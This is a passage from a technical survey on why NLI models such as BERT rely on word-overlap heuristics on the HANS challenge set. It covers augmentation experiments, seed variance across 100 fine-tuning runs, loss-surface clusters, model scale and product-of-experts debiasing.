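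By McCoy's count, only about one MNLI pair in 160 has full overlap, and only one in 1,500 has full overlap without entailment. A sample of a few dozen pairs would probably contain no counterexamples to the overlap heuristic and at most one or two examples supporting it. BERT must have picked up the bias from something else, perhaps the looser association between shared words and entailment, or an existing tendency to answer "yes" when words are repeated. The balanced scores before fine-tuning don't rule out such a tendency, because BERT was then right on only 42% of ordinary MNLI pairs and could barely do the task.

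## Experiments that change the training data

If models fail on HANS because MNLI contains few contradicting examples, adding more of them to the training set should help. McCoy and colleagues tested this by generating 30,000 new pairs from the thirty HANS templates, none of which were in the test set. They added these pairs to MNLI, enlarging it by about 8%, and retrained all four of their original models. The accuracies below are in percent.

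| Model | Non-entailment after retraining: overlap / subsequence / constituent | MNLI test set, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DA (bag of words) | 26 / 74 / 100 | 72.4 → 66.0 |
| ESIM (sequential) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 77.3 → 77.6 |
| SPINN (tree-based) | 90 / 100 / 100 | 67.0 → 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 / 100 / 100 | 84.1 → 84.4 |

Every model still got at least 92% of the entailed pairs right. BERT had originally got 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailed pairs right, and now got them all right. So did ESIM, although it had started at 1% or 2% and lacked BERT's pretraining.

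DA ignores word order, so it inevitably failed on most of the overlap pairs. It still got every non-entailed constituent pair right, because a single word such as "unless", "or" or "probably" determines the label of those pairs.

### Learning the rule or learning the templates

The new training pairs came from the same thirty templates as the test pairs, so a model could have learned a separate rule for each template. For instance, it might have learned that sentences like "The managers near the scientist resigned" never entail their last three words, here "the scientist resigned", without learning how to identify a subject in general.

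Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens when a model gets a small dose of a challenge set. They took models already trained on an ordinary dataset, continued training them on a few challenge examples, and tested them on both kinds of data. They distinguished three outcomes:

- The model catches up on the challenge set and does no worse on the original data. The original training set probably lacked examples of this kind.
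- Neither score changes. The model itself probably can't handle the challenge.
- The score on the original data falls. The two datasets probably conflict in some way, for example because their labels occur in different proportions.

Applying the method to ESIM and DA on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues produced all three outcomes. On hypotheses padded with "and true is true", ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost after training on 100 examples. On misspelled words, neither model improved much. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples brought ESIM's accuracy up to its MNLI level, but its accuracy on MNLI then dropped substantially.

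A hundred sentences are too few to teach a model arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label over 80% of the numerical test. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The padding test has a similar weakness, since the added words never change and a model only has to learn to ignore them. A quick recovery is good evidence that the original training data left a gap, but it doesn't show what the model learned in order to fill it.

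### Leaving templates out

McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments to check whether the models had memorized templates. In each, they left six of the thirty templates out of the added pairs and tested the models on those six. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the main constructions that have both an entailed and a non-entailed version. Each cell lists accuracy on non-entailed pairs first, then on entailed pairs.

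| Withheld construction | Trained on MNLI alone | Trained with the other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (overlap pairs) | 25% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Relative clause (overlap pairs) | 18% / 99% | 84% / 100% |
| "Probably", "certainly" and similar | 8% / 100% | 84% / 96% |
| Clause after "said", "remembered" and similar | 22% / 99% | 98% / 43% |
| Main clause after an "unless" or "although" clause | 0% / 100% | 17% / 97% |
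| Clause after "unless", "because" and similar | 50% / 100% | 100% / 3% |
| Conjunction (overlap pairs) | 39% / 77% | 8% / 100% |
| Passive | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

The first three rows show real transfer. BERT learned to reject non-entailed pairs of a kind that the added data didn't include, and it still accepted the entailed ones. In the row for "unless" and "because", the perfect score on "unless" doesn't show transfer, because BERT now also wrongly rejects the inference from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" to "The banker ran."

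The passive row combines two experiments. In one, all the passives in the added pairs were entailed, and in the other, none were. BERT got 0% of the withheld kind right both times. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT failed on the entailed passives because it had seen only non-entailed examples and learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis. The other result fits the opposite rule, that a passive premise always entails its hypothesis. In both experiments, BERT seems to have replaced the old shortcut with a new one, using the passive form as a cue for the label.

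Across all thirty templates, BERT's average accuracy on withheld pairs was 64%, compared with 55% after training on MNLI alone. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 12% to 56%, while accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98% to 73%. ESIM's average rose only from 50% to 53%. (These averages are calculated from the published results for each template; McCoy and colleagues do not report them.) ESIM could learn all thirty templates perfectly but transfer almost nothing to new ones. BERT transferred more, possibly because of its pretraining, though the two networks also differ in size and design.

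Retraining with all thirty templates also improved BERT's accuracy on the comparisons by Dasgupta and colleagues, such as which of two people is more cheerful, even though HANS has no comparisons and a different vocabulary. On short comparisons, accuracy on the non-entailed examples rose from 28% to 73%. BERT still got all the entailed ones right, but these are easy because the hypothesis repeats the premise. On long comparisons, with phrases like "the dog with glasses in a white dress", accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the short ones benefited more because most HANS sentences are short. If so, part of what BERT learned depended on sentence length, which is unrelated to syntax.

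### Swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences

Min and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish the missed connection hypothesis from the representational inadequacy hypothesis. Under the first, BERT already represents the relevant syntax but fails to use it for inference. A few examples of one construction should then be enough to teach it to use syntax, and it should improve on other constructions too. Under the second, BERT lacks the syntactic information and has to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference. That would take many more examples, and training on one construction would do little for the rest.

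They made the examples from MNLI sentences instead of HANS templates, so that BERT couldn't succeed by memorizing the form of the test. They used the parse trees supplied with MNLI to find sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, excluding pronouns, the verbs "be" and "have", and the noisy telephone transcripts. Then they changed each sentence in one of two ways. *Inversion* swaps the subject and object, which normally changes the meaning. *Passivization* turns the sentence into the passive, which preserves the meaning.

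One MNLI premise reads "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", referring to paintings by the artist El Greco. Its entailed hypothesis is "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos." From this pair they could make five new ones:

| Method | New premise | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | Old premise | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | Non-entailment |
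| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | Old hypothesis | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | Non-entailment |
| Passivization, original premise | Old premise | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | Entailment |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | Old hypothesis | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | Entailment |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | Old hypothesis | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos. | Non-entailment |

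In the "transformed hypothesis" versions, the old hypothesis becomes the premise, so both sentences of the new pair come from a single source sentence and overlap almost completely. The method therefore doesn't need an NLI dataset, since any text with suitable sentences would do.

Some of the resulting sentences are absurd, as when "The carriage made a lot of noise" becomes "A lot of noise made the carriage." BERT might therefore learn to reject absurd hypotheses without looking at the premise. But that wouldn't help it on HANS, where every noun is a plausible subject or object.

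Min and colleagues made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 examples and added each set separately to MNLI. The set of 405 is only about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, but MNLI itself has just 261 examples that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. As a control, they shuffled the words of both sentences in ordinary MNLI pairs and gave each pair a random label.

They fine-tuned BERT five times on each combination of method and size, and fifteen times for the most successful method. For comparison, 100 runs of BERT trained on MNLI alone averaged 28% accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs, higher than the 16% from the single model in the original HANS study. The table gives average accuracy on the same pairs after augmentation.

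| Added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Inversion, original premise | 7% | 40% | 44% |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| Passivization, original premise | 23% | 35% | 54% |
| Inversion and passivization, transformed hypothesis | 32% | 64% | 71% |
| Shuffled words, random label | 26% | 19% | 35% |

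The best method raised accuracy from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. BERT classified every subject/object swap in HANS correctly after seeing 405 inversions, up from 19% with none and 53% with 101. More importantly, it improved on sentences that the added data didn't contain. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", rose from 41% to 89%, and accuracy on those with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%.

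Tripling the set from 405 to 1,215 examples made little difference. The missed connection hypothesis predicts this kind of result, in which a few examples produce most of the improvement and the benefit spreads to other constructions.

### A shift away from "entailment"

All of these gains are on non-entailed pairs, and a model can improve on those just by answering *entailment* less often. Suppose a model can't distinguish entailed passives from non-entailed ones and answers *entailment* for 90% of both. It gets 90% of the entailed pairs right and 10% of the others, for an average of 50%. If more training makes it answer *entailment* for only 40% of both, its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises from 10% to 60%, but its average stays at 50% because it still can't tell the two kinds apart.

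*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which models were fine-tuned on MNLI with an extra input, a graph of each sentence's meaning that records who did what to whom. The ordinary models answered *entailment* on 94.7% of HANS pairs. With the graph written out as text next to the sentences, they answered *non-entailment* on 86.6%. Half of HANS is non-entailment, so these percentages imply that accuracy on that half rose from at most 11% to at least 73%. That half alone would suggest that the graphs helped a great deal, but the paper reports no better generalization to HANS.

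The inversion data could easily cause such a shift, because every inverted pair is a non-entailment. Liu and colleagues warn that further training on examples that mostly share one label may teach a model only to predict that label. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, since its labels were random.

Averaging the accuracies on entailed and non-entailed pairs helps show whether a model distinguishes them better or just predicts one label more often. The next table gives these averages for BERT with no added examples and with 1,215 inversions. Min and colleagues report the separate accuracies in their appendix, but the averages were calculated for this report.

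| HANS pairs | Non-entailed right | Entailed right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (overlap pairs) | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| Relative clauses (overlap pairs) | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunctions (overlap pairs) | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |
| All overlap pairs | 28% → 73% | 96% → 77% | 62% → 75% |
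| All subsequence pairs | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52% → 54% |
| All constituent pairs | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 57.5% |

Part of the headline gain comes from a shift toward predicting non-entailment. On the overlap pairs, accuracy rises 45 points on non-entailments but falls 19 points on entailments, for an average gain of 13. The small improvement on subsequences nearly disappears when averaged the same way. But BERT clearly got better at telling entailed from non-entailed pairs with relative clauses and prepositional phrases, although the inversion data never paired the two kinds.

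The mixed set of 405 inversions and passivizations, which includes both entailed and non-entailed pairs, gives further evidence that the shift isn't the full explanation. BERT trained with this set got 64% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right and still got 92% of the entailed ones, for an average of 78%. Min and colleagues rank inversion alone above the mixture because they compare accuracy on non-entailments. On HANS as a whole, the mixture did slightly better, at 65% against 63% for 405 inversions, though it had only five runs.

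A higher average doesn't necessarily mean that BERT learned anything new about relative clauses. BERT may already have given the entailed pairs somewhat higher entailment scores than the non-entailed ones, but still labeled most of both as *entailment* because it was so biased toward that answer. Reducing the bias would then reveal a distinction it could already draw. This would also fit the missed connection hypothesis, since the information would have been in the model before it was trained on the new examples.

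### What BERT may have learned from the swaps

Min and colleagues conclude that inversion taught BERT to use abstract syntactic representations. But the nouns before and after the verb swap places in every inverted pair, so their results also fit a simpler explanation, that BERT learned to reject a hypothesis when a noun has switched sides of the verb, without working out which noun is the subject.

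This rule gives the right answer on most of the overlap pairs that improved. For example, the banker comes after "called" in the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", but before it in the non-entailed hypothesis "The banker called the tourists". A noun also changes sides of the verb in the non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases and conjunctions.

In a passive sentence, the noun that comes first receives the action. As in the pairs about the judge and the actor, the nouns keep their order in the hypothesis when the passive does not entail it and swap places when it does. The rule of accepting a hypothesis only when the nouns keep their order therefore gets both kinds wrong. BERT moved toward this rule with 1,215 inversions, accepting 87% of the non-entailed passives and only 67% of the entailed ones, which is worse overall than guessing.

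Another construction distinguishes the two explanations. "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" entails "The judges saw the athlete", although "the athlete" comes before "saw" in the first sentence and after it in the second. BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell from 98% to 76%, but it still accepted most of them, so it can't have been following the rule strictly. This explanation is an interpretation of the published scores, and Min and colleagues did not test it.

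For the passives, they suggest instead that BERT's pretraining may not have given it a good enough representation of the construction, in which case representational inadequacy would hold there. Their best evidence is that even the large passivization set left accuracy on non-entailed HANS passives at 1%. However, the added pairs have active premises and passive hypotheses, the reverse of the HANS pairs. BERT did get all the passives right when McCoy and colleagues trained it on HANS-like pairs with both labels, so it can learn to handle them, at least within a template. This doesn't show whether BERT already knew the passive or learned it from the 2,000 passive examples.

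One reason the subsequence pairs stayed hard is that an inverted hypothesis is never an unbroken stretch of its premise, so the added data contain no evidence against the subsequence heuristic. By contrast, MNLI has 189 non-entailed pairs that fall under lexical overlap alone. Adding 405 inversions to them lowers the share of examples in that category that support the heuristic from 82% to about 60%, ignoring small changes in verb endings.

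BERT did improve on one subsequence construction. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary" rose from 2% to 50%. But its accuracy on entailed pairs such as "The artists avoided the actors that performed" and "The artists avoided the actors" fell from 99% to 71%. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from BERT rejecting more hypotheses that shorten the premise, whether or not the premise entails them.

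The experiment is strong evidence that MNLI's lack of examples causes much of the failure, because a few hundred sentences couldn't have taught BERT relative clauses from scratch, especially when the added transformation had nothing to do with them. The evidence that BERT then used syntax in the full sense is weaker, because a model can learn the inverted examples equally well by attending to grammatical role or to position. When both fit the training data, which one the model uses depends on how it learns.

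### Training data written by language models

Developers increasingly train language models on text that similar models have written. If the model that wrote the text relies on the overlap heuristics, a model trained on that text might rely on them even more. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested this with Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta.

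They fine-tuned one copy of the model on MNLI to write new premise-hypothesis pairs for a given label, and used it to generate about 1.8 million pairs. They fine-tuned other copies to label pairs, using between 5,000 and 391,722 MNLI examples, and kept one copy with no NLI training. Then they trained each labelling model further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples, either from the synthetic pairs or from MNLI itself, to separate the effect of synthetic text from that of extra training.

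A third kind of training set was deliberately biased so that every entailed hypothesis, and no other, used only words from its premise. If training data affects the heuristic, this set should strengthen it.

Zhang and Pavlick expected ordinary synthetic data to improve accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS. They saw this pattern clearly only in the model that started with 20,000 MNLI examples. The model that started with the full training set also lost accuracy on HANS, but its accuracy didn't fall steadily as the synthetic set grew. In most settings, extra MNLI data raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than synthetic data did. The biased set drove accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs towards zero. Zhang and Pavlick conclude that training on unfiltered synthetic data probably wouldn't make the problem much worse.

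Their corpus counts suggest why. Full overlap is more common in the synthetic pairs (1.5%) than in MNLI (0.6%), but it predicts the label about equally well in both, since 92% of the full-overlap pairs are entailments in the synthetic data and 90% in MNLI. (These percentages come from adding up their counts for each label.) The model that wrote the synthetic pairs reproduced the imbalance without greatly increasing it. The imbalance is much stronger in the biased set, where a third of the examples have full overlap, all of them entailments, so that set doesn't show how a moderate increase would affect a model.

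*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite SNLI premises so that the label changes but the hypothesis stays the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", one rewritten premise puts the boys on a trampoline indoors. Each hypothesis phrase suspected of giving away the label then occurs with two different labels and stops being a useful cue. After training on such pairs, a small model labelled both members of 81.0% of test pairs correctly, up from 63.5%. The method targets only cues in the hypothesis, so it need not produce non-entailed hypotheses built entirely from the premise's words, which MNLI and SNLI lack.

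Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained BERT on rewritten MNLI pairs and tested it on HANS. A language model rewrote the pairs following twelve instructions, such as raising or lowering word overlap, adding a negation or lengthening the hypothesis. The rewrites were meant to keep the original label, and another model filtered out those whose label seemed to have changed. With 12,000 steps of training on rewrites, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 59.0% to 64.7%, averaged over three runs. On non-entailed pairs it rose from 20.0% to 31.7%. These figures imply that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at about 98%, so the gain here did not come from a general shift away from predicting *entailment*.

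The cause of the gain is less clear. With only 4,000 steps on the rewrites, accuracy on HANS was 59.4%, almost the same as without them. The comparison doesn't include a BERT model that spent the extra steps on unedited MNLI pairs, so longer training might account for some of the improvement. Alavi also found that the language model almost never wrote non-entailed pairs with full overlap, even when instructed to increase overlap. Such pairs made up at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites. They make up under 0.1% of MNLI, though, so even a small share of the rewrites could have added many useful examples.

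Newer models gained less from the same method. DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, rose from 54.8% to 58.8% on non-entailed pairs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, rose from 36.4% to 38.7%.

Alavi also tried to find the shortcuts automatically. He used a language model to compare pairs that BERT labelled confidently and correctly with pairs it found difficult, and to propose explanations for the difference. The explanations included complex sentences and emotive language, but never word overlap between the two sentences in a pair. The accompanying word counts didn't reveal the overlap either. Somebody still had to suspect this shortcut before they could write examples against it.

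A further version of the experiment suggests that weakening one shortcut may make BERT rely more on others, including overlap. BERT was trained against one kind of rewrite at a time, each time the kind that most changed its answers. The first kind chosen always made the hypothesis longer, and accuracy on HANS then fell from 59.0% to 56.6%. It rose to 62.3% as the training covered more kinds of rewrite. The initial drop is only about twice the typical variation between runs, so it is weak evidence on its own.

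*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes a different addition to the training signal, general guidance about the task in ordinary language. When models were trained on a small subset of MNLI, this guidance raised accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 39.2% to 47.5% for a LLaMA model and from 45.1% to 50.3% for a Qwen model. Both models still got about half of these pairs wrong. Overall accuracy on HANS also improved, while accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same.

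Some developers add HANS samples to the training data. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for judging logical arguments that was trained partly on HANS samples to discourage reliance on word overlap. This may well help the system judge arguments, but HANS can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

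## Same training data, different outcomes: random seeds, model size and reweighting

If gaps in MNLI fully explained syntactic blindness, two copies of BERT trained on MNLI should fail on the same HANS pairs. Researchers can test this by keeping the training data fixed and changing something else, such as the random seed, the model's size or the weight of each example in the loss. If accuracy on HANS then changes, the data alone did not determine it. The data may still be partly responsible, because a dataset with more examples that contradict word-overlap shortcuts would leave fewer wrong rules for a model to learn.

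### One hundred runs of BERT

Fine-tuning BERT involves two sources of randomness, the starting values of the new weights that turn its vector into label scores and the order of the training examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and varied only these two things. Every run started from the same pretrained network and made three passes, or *epochs*, over the training set.

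The 100 runs performed similarly on MNLI's development set. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. All 100 also mislabeled the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs. One of those pairs is a role swap written by a crowdworker. In the premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and in the hypothesis he borrows Whitebelly.

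On HANS, the same runs differed enormously.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase (overlap pairs) | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause (overlap pairs) | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction (overlap pairs) | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Clause after "unless" and similar | 14% | 70% | 41% |
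| Main clause after an "unless" clause | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| All overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 24% | 13% |

Some runs learned to distinguish entailed from non-entailed overlap pairs better than others, although all had the same training data. Every run got between 93% and 98% of the entailed pairs right, so the higher scores on non-entailed pairs did not come simply from answering *entailment* less often. The run that scored 55% on the non-entailed pairs averaged at least 74% over both kinds, while the run that scored 5% averaged less than 52%, which is about what guessing would give.

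McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many *local minima*, parameter settings that no small change improves. If several fit MNLI equally well, small random differences early in training determine which one a run reaches. They contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars. They think that either a stronger inductive bias or a training set that covers more constructions would make the outcome depend less on chance.

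Accuracy on a few constructions hardly varied between runs. No run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right, or more than 3% of the main clauses after "unless". Some random seeds made BERT somewhat sensitive to who did what in active sentences, but none did so for passives.

### What this does to results from single runs

The original HANS study reported one BERT model, which got 0% of the subject/object swaps right. That is the lowest score in the table's range, so BERT looked more uniformly blind to syntax than it would have in a typical run. The study also found that SPINN, a tree-based model, got 6% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, compared with 4% for BERT. But BERT's own score on those pairs varies from 1% to 14% between runs, so the gap doesn't show whether parse trees help.

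On the non-entailed overlap pairs, the standard deviation across the 100 runs was 12 points. If a researcher trains one model with a new method and one without, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2) from chance alone, so a gain of 15 points would be unremarkable. Averaging five runs of each method reduces that standard deviation to about 8 points.

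By this standard, the 45-point gain that Min and colleagues got from subject/object inversions is safe. Some of their smaller contrasts are not, such as the fall from 41% to 31% when they enlarged one of the passivization sets, which rests on five runs at each size. (These calculations assume that augmented runs vary about as much as ordinary ones.)

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT. McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating the pretraining as well would make the results vary more.

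### Two regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the 100 trained models and asked whether the good and bad ones had settled in different places. The *loss surface* assigns a loss to every possible setting of the model's parameters, as a map assigns a height to every location. To look at the ground between two trained models with parameters θ_A and θ_B, they computed the blends

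θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

with α running from 0 to 1, and measured the loss of each blend on ordinary MNLI pairs. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest value of

L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss. If two models each have a loss of 0.5, for example, and the blend halfway between them has the highest loss on the line, at 0.7, the barrier is 0.2 high.

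They first compared the five models with the highest accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs and the five with the lowest. Models within each group connected well, but paths between the groups usually crossed a barrier. They then grouped the models by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair, a measure they call the *convexity gap*. The models formed two clusters, and a model's position relative to them predicted its accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs much better than the sharpness of its minimum, which other researchers have linked to poor generalization.

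This finding is notable because the barriers show up in the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. HANS played no part in measuring them. The MNLI loss surface therefore distinguishes strategies that MNLI accuracy can barely distinguish. (It can distinguish them a little, since Juneja and colleagues also found that MNLI performance differed between the clusters.)

They call the larger cluster syntax-aware. Its models do better on non-entailed overlap pairs but tend to accept constituents of the premise as entailed, and a model can single out constituents only if it has some grasp of phrase structure. The smaller cluster behaves more like a bag of words, yet its models do somewhat better on the non-entailed constituent pairs. This is surprising because a model that accepts anything with full overlap should accept constituents too. Ignoring structure may matter less on these pairs because single words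 such as "unless" decide many of the labels. The differences are small, since no run got more than 24% of these pairs right.

More training may not move a model out of the worse basin. Juneja and colleagues followed runs over time on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a paraphrase dataset that shows a similar split. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the better cluster, but those well inside the worse one became more firmly settled there.

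### Training for longer and with larger models

On MNLI, more training does change a good deal. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes and tested them on the overlap third of HANS after one epoch and after six. They summarize each model by its HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where it is wrong.

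A model that always answers *entailment* when overlap is complete has a HEUR of 100. A lower score means less reliance on the heuristic. The figures below are medians of six runs with different seeds and learning rates. The last column, added here, averages the two median accuracies.

| Model | Epochs | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right | HEUR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 | 50% |
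| BERT, smaller | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 | 53% |
| BERT, larger | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 | 59% |
| BERT, larger | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 | 75% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 | 55% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 | 87% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 | 91% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 | 96% |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs rose by at most 1.5 points between the first and sixth epochs, so anyone tracking only that accuracy would have missed these changes.

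However, HEUR can improve without a model becoming much more accurate, since random guessing would score a perfect 0. The smaller BERT's HEUR fell by 75 points, the largest improvement in the table, but its average accuracy rose only from 50% to 53%. It stopped favouring *entailment* without learning to tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. The other three models did learn to do this. The smaller RoBERTa, for example, gained 67 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost almost nothing on the entailed ones.

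Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) earlier reported the same trends on all of HANS in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained each model for up to 20 epochs, kept the version that did best on MNLI, and averaged the results of five runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's design, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, smaller | 84.5% | 62.5% |
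| BERT, larger | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has much the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text. Size and pretraining therefore both seem to matter when the NLI data stay the same. The larger RoBERTa scored 77% on all of HANS, well below the 96% that Bandel's group found on the overlap pairs. The two groups trained their models differently, but the gap suggests that most of the remaining errors are on subsequences and constituents.

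### How a few contradicting examples can be enough

Tu and colleagues considered two explanations for the improvement. Pretraining might have taught the models enough English to handle patterns absent from MNLI, or it might have made them better at learning from the few contradicting examples in MNLI. They counted 727 non-entailed training pairs with full overlap, compared with 261 in the original HANS study.

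To decide between these explanations, they ranked MNLI's non-entailed pairs by overlap, removed progressively more of the highest-overlap pairs, and retrained the models. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance, like the network without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

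The pretrained models had therefore learned from MNLI itself to resist the heuristic. The 727 full-overlap pairs can't have been their only source, because a 6.4% cut removes about 25,000 pairs, and most of those must have a hypothesis with at least one word that the premise lacks. BERT apparently also learns something useful from non-entailment pairs with nearly full overlap, which corpus counts limited to full overlap leave out.

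The experiment also explains why extra epochs help. Tu and colleagues separately tracked the non-entailed training pairs with at least 80% overlap. BERT's loss on them took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, and its accuracy on similar development pairs kept rising until about epoch 10, while accuracy on all development pairs levelled off around epoch 5. Most researchers stop after three or four epochs because MNLI accuracy has stopped improving by then, but the model is still learning these rare pairs.

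Other kinds of counterexample may need to be more numerous for models to learn from them. QQP has 247 pairs of questions that contain exactly the same words but aren't paraphrases, yet model size and pretraining did little to improve accuracy on the matching challenge set, PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on the challenge sets, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS pairs are longer, averaging 20.7 words to 9.2 for HANS, and have deeper parse trees. HANS is therefore an easy test of whether a model can learn from a few counterexamples, and results on it may overstate that ability.

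Bandel and colleagues tested whether the advantage of larger models appears before fine-tuning. They ranked 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured how well larger and smaller pretrained models predicted the words. The larger models did 4–8% better on the probable sentences and 15–33% better on the improbable ones. This fits the idea that larger models are better at learning uncommon patterns, but predicting improbable sentences and learning from uncommon NLI pairs are different skills, and the link between them is still a conjecture.

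### Making the shortcut less rewarding

Researchers can make the rare pairs count for more in training instead of waiting for a model to learn them. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) does this in two stages.

The first stage trains a *bias-only model* that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, this model was a simple linear classifier with five inputs, including whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, what share of them do, and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise.

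In the second stage, they freeze this model and train the main one alongside it. For each pair, the training program multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p̂(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_bias(label).

This combination is called a *product of experts*. Training computes the loss from p̂ but updates only the main model. At test time, the main model runs without the bias-only model.

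An invented example shows how this changes what pays. Suppose the bias-only model gives every full-overlap pair 90% for *entailment* and 5% each for *neutral* and *contradiction*, close to the real proportions in MNLI. One training pair is a supporting example, with the label *entailment*. The other is a contradicting example, with the label *neutral*. There are nine of the first kind for each of the second. Three possible main models have these losses:

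| Main model | Ordinary training: supporting / contradicting / average | Product of experts: supporting / contradicting / average |
|---|---|---|
| No preference (1/3 for each label) | 1.10 / 1.10 / 1.10 | 0.11 / 3.00 / 0.39 |
| Follows overlap (90% *entailment* on both) | 0.11 / 3.00 / 0.39 | 0.01 / 5.79 / 0.58 |
| Tells them apart (90% for the right label) | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.72 / 0.08 |

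In ordinary training, a model that starts with no preference can cut its average loss from 1.10 to 0.39 just by adopting the heuristic. In the product, the bias-only model already brings the loss down to 0.39. If the main model adopts the heuristic as well, the combination becomes overconfident and the average loss rises to 0.58. The main model can lower the loss below 0.39 only by learning something that overlap doesn't reveal.

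This changes the size of each update, because the push on the correct label's score is 1 minus that label's combined probability. For the model with no preference, the push in ordinary training is 0.67 on both pairs. Using the product lowers it to 0.10 on the supporting pair and raises it to 0.95 on the contradicting one.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* shows that the main model learns nothing from a pair when the biased model is certain and correct, and learns exactly as in ordinary training when the biased model gives every label the same probability. The paper's method, DRiFt, adds the two models' scores before the softmax, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities afterwards, but it uses a different biased model. The version with hand-made features receives the shared words, the unshared words, the presence of "not" and the difference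 in length, and gets 65.4% on MNLI with these alone.

A simpler alternative leaves the predictions alone and multiplies each pair's loss by

1 − p_bias(correct label).

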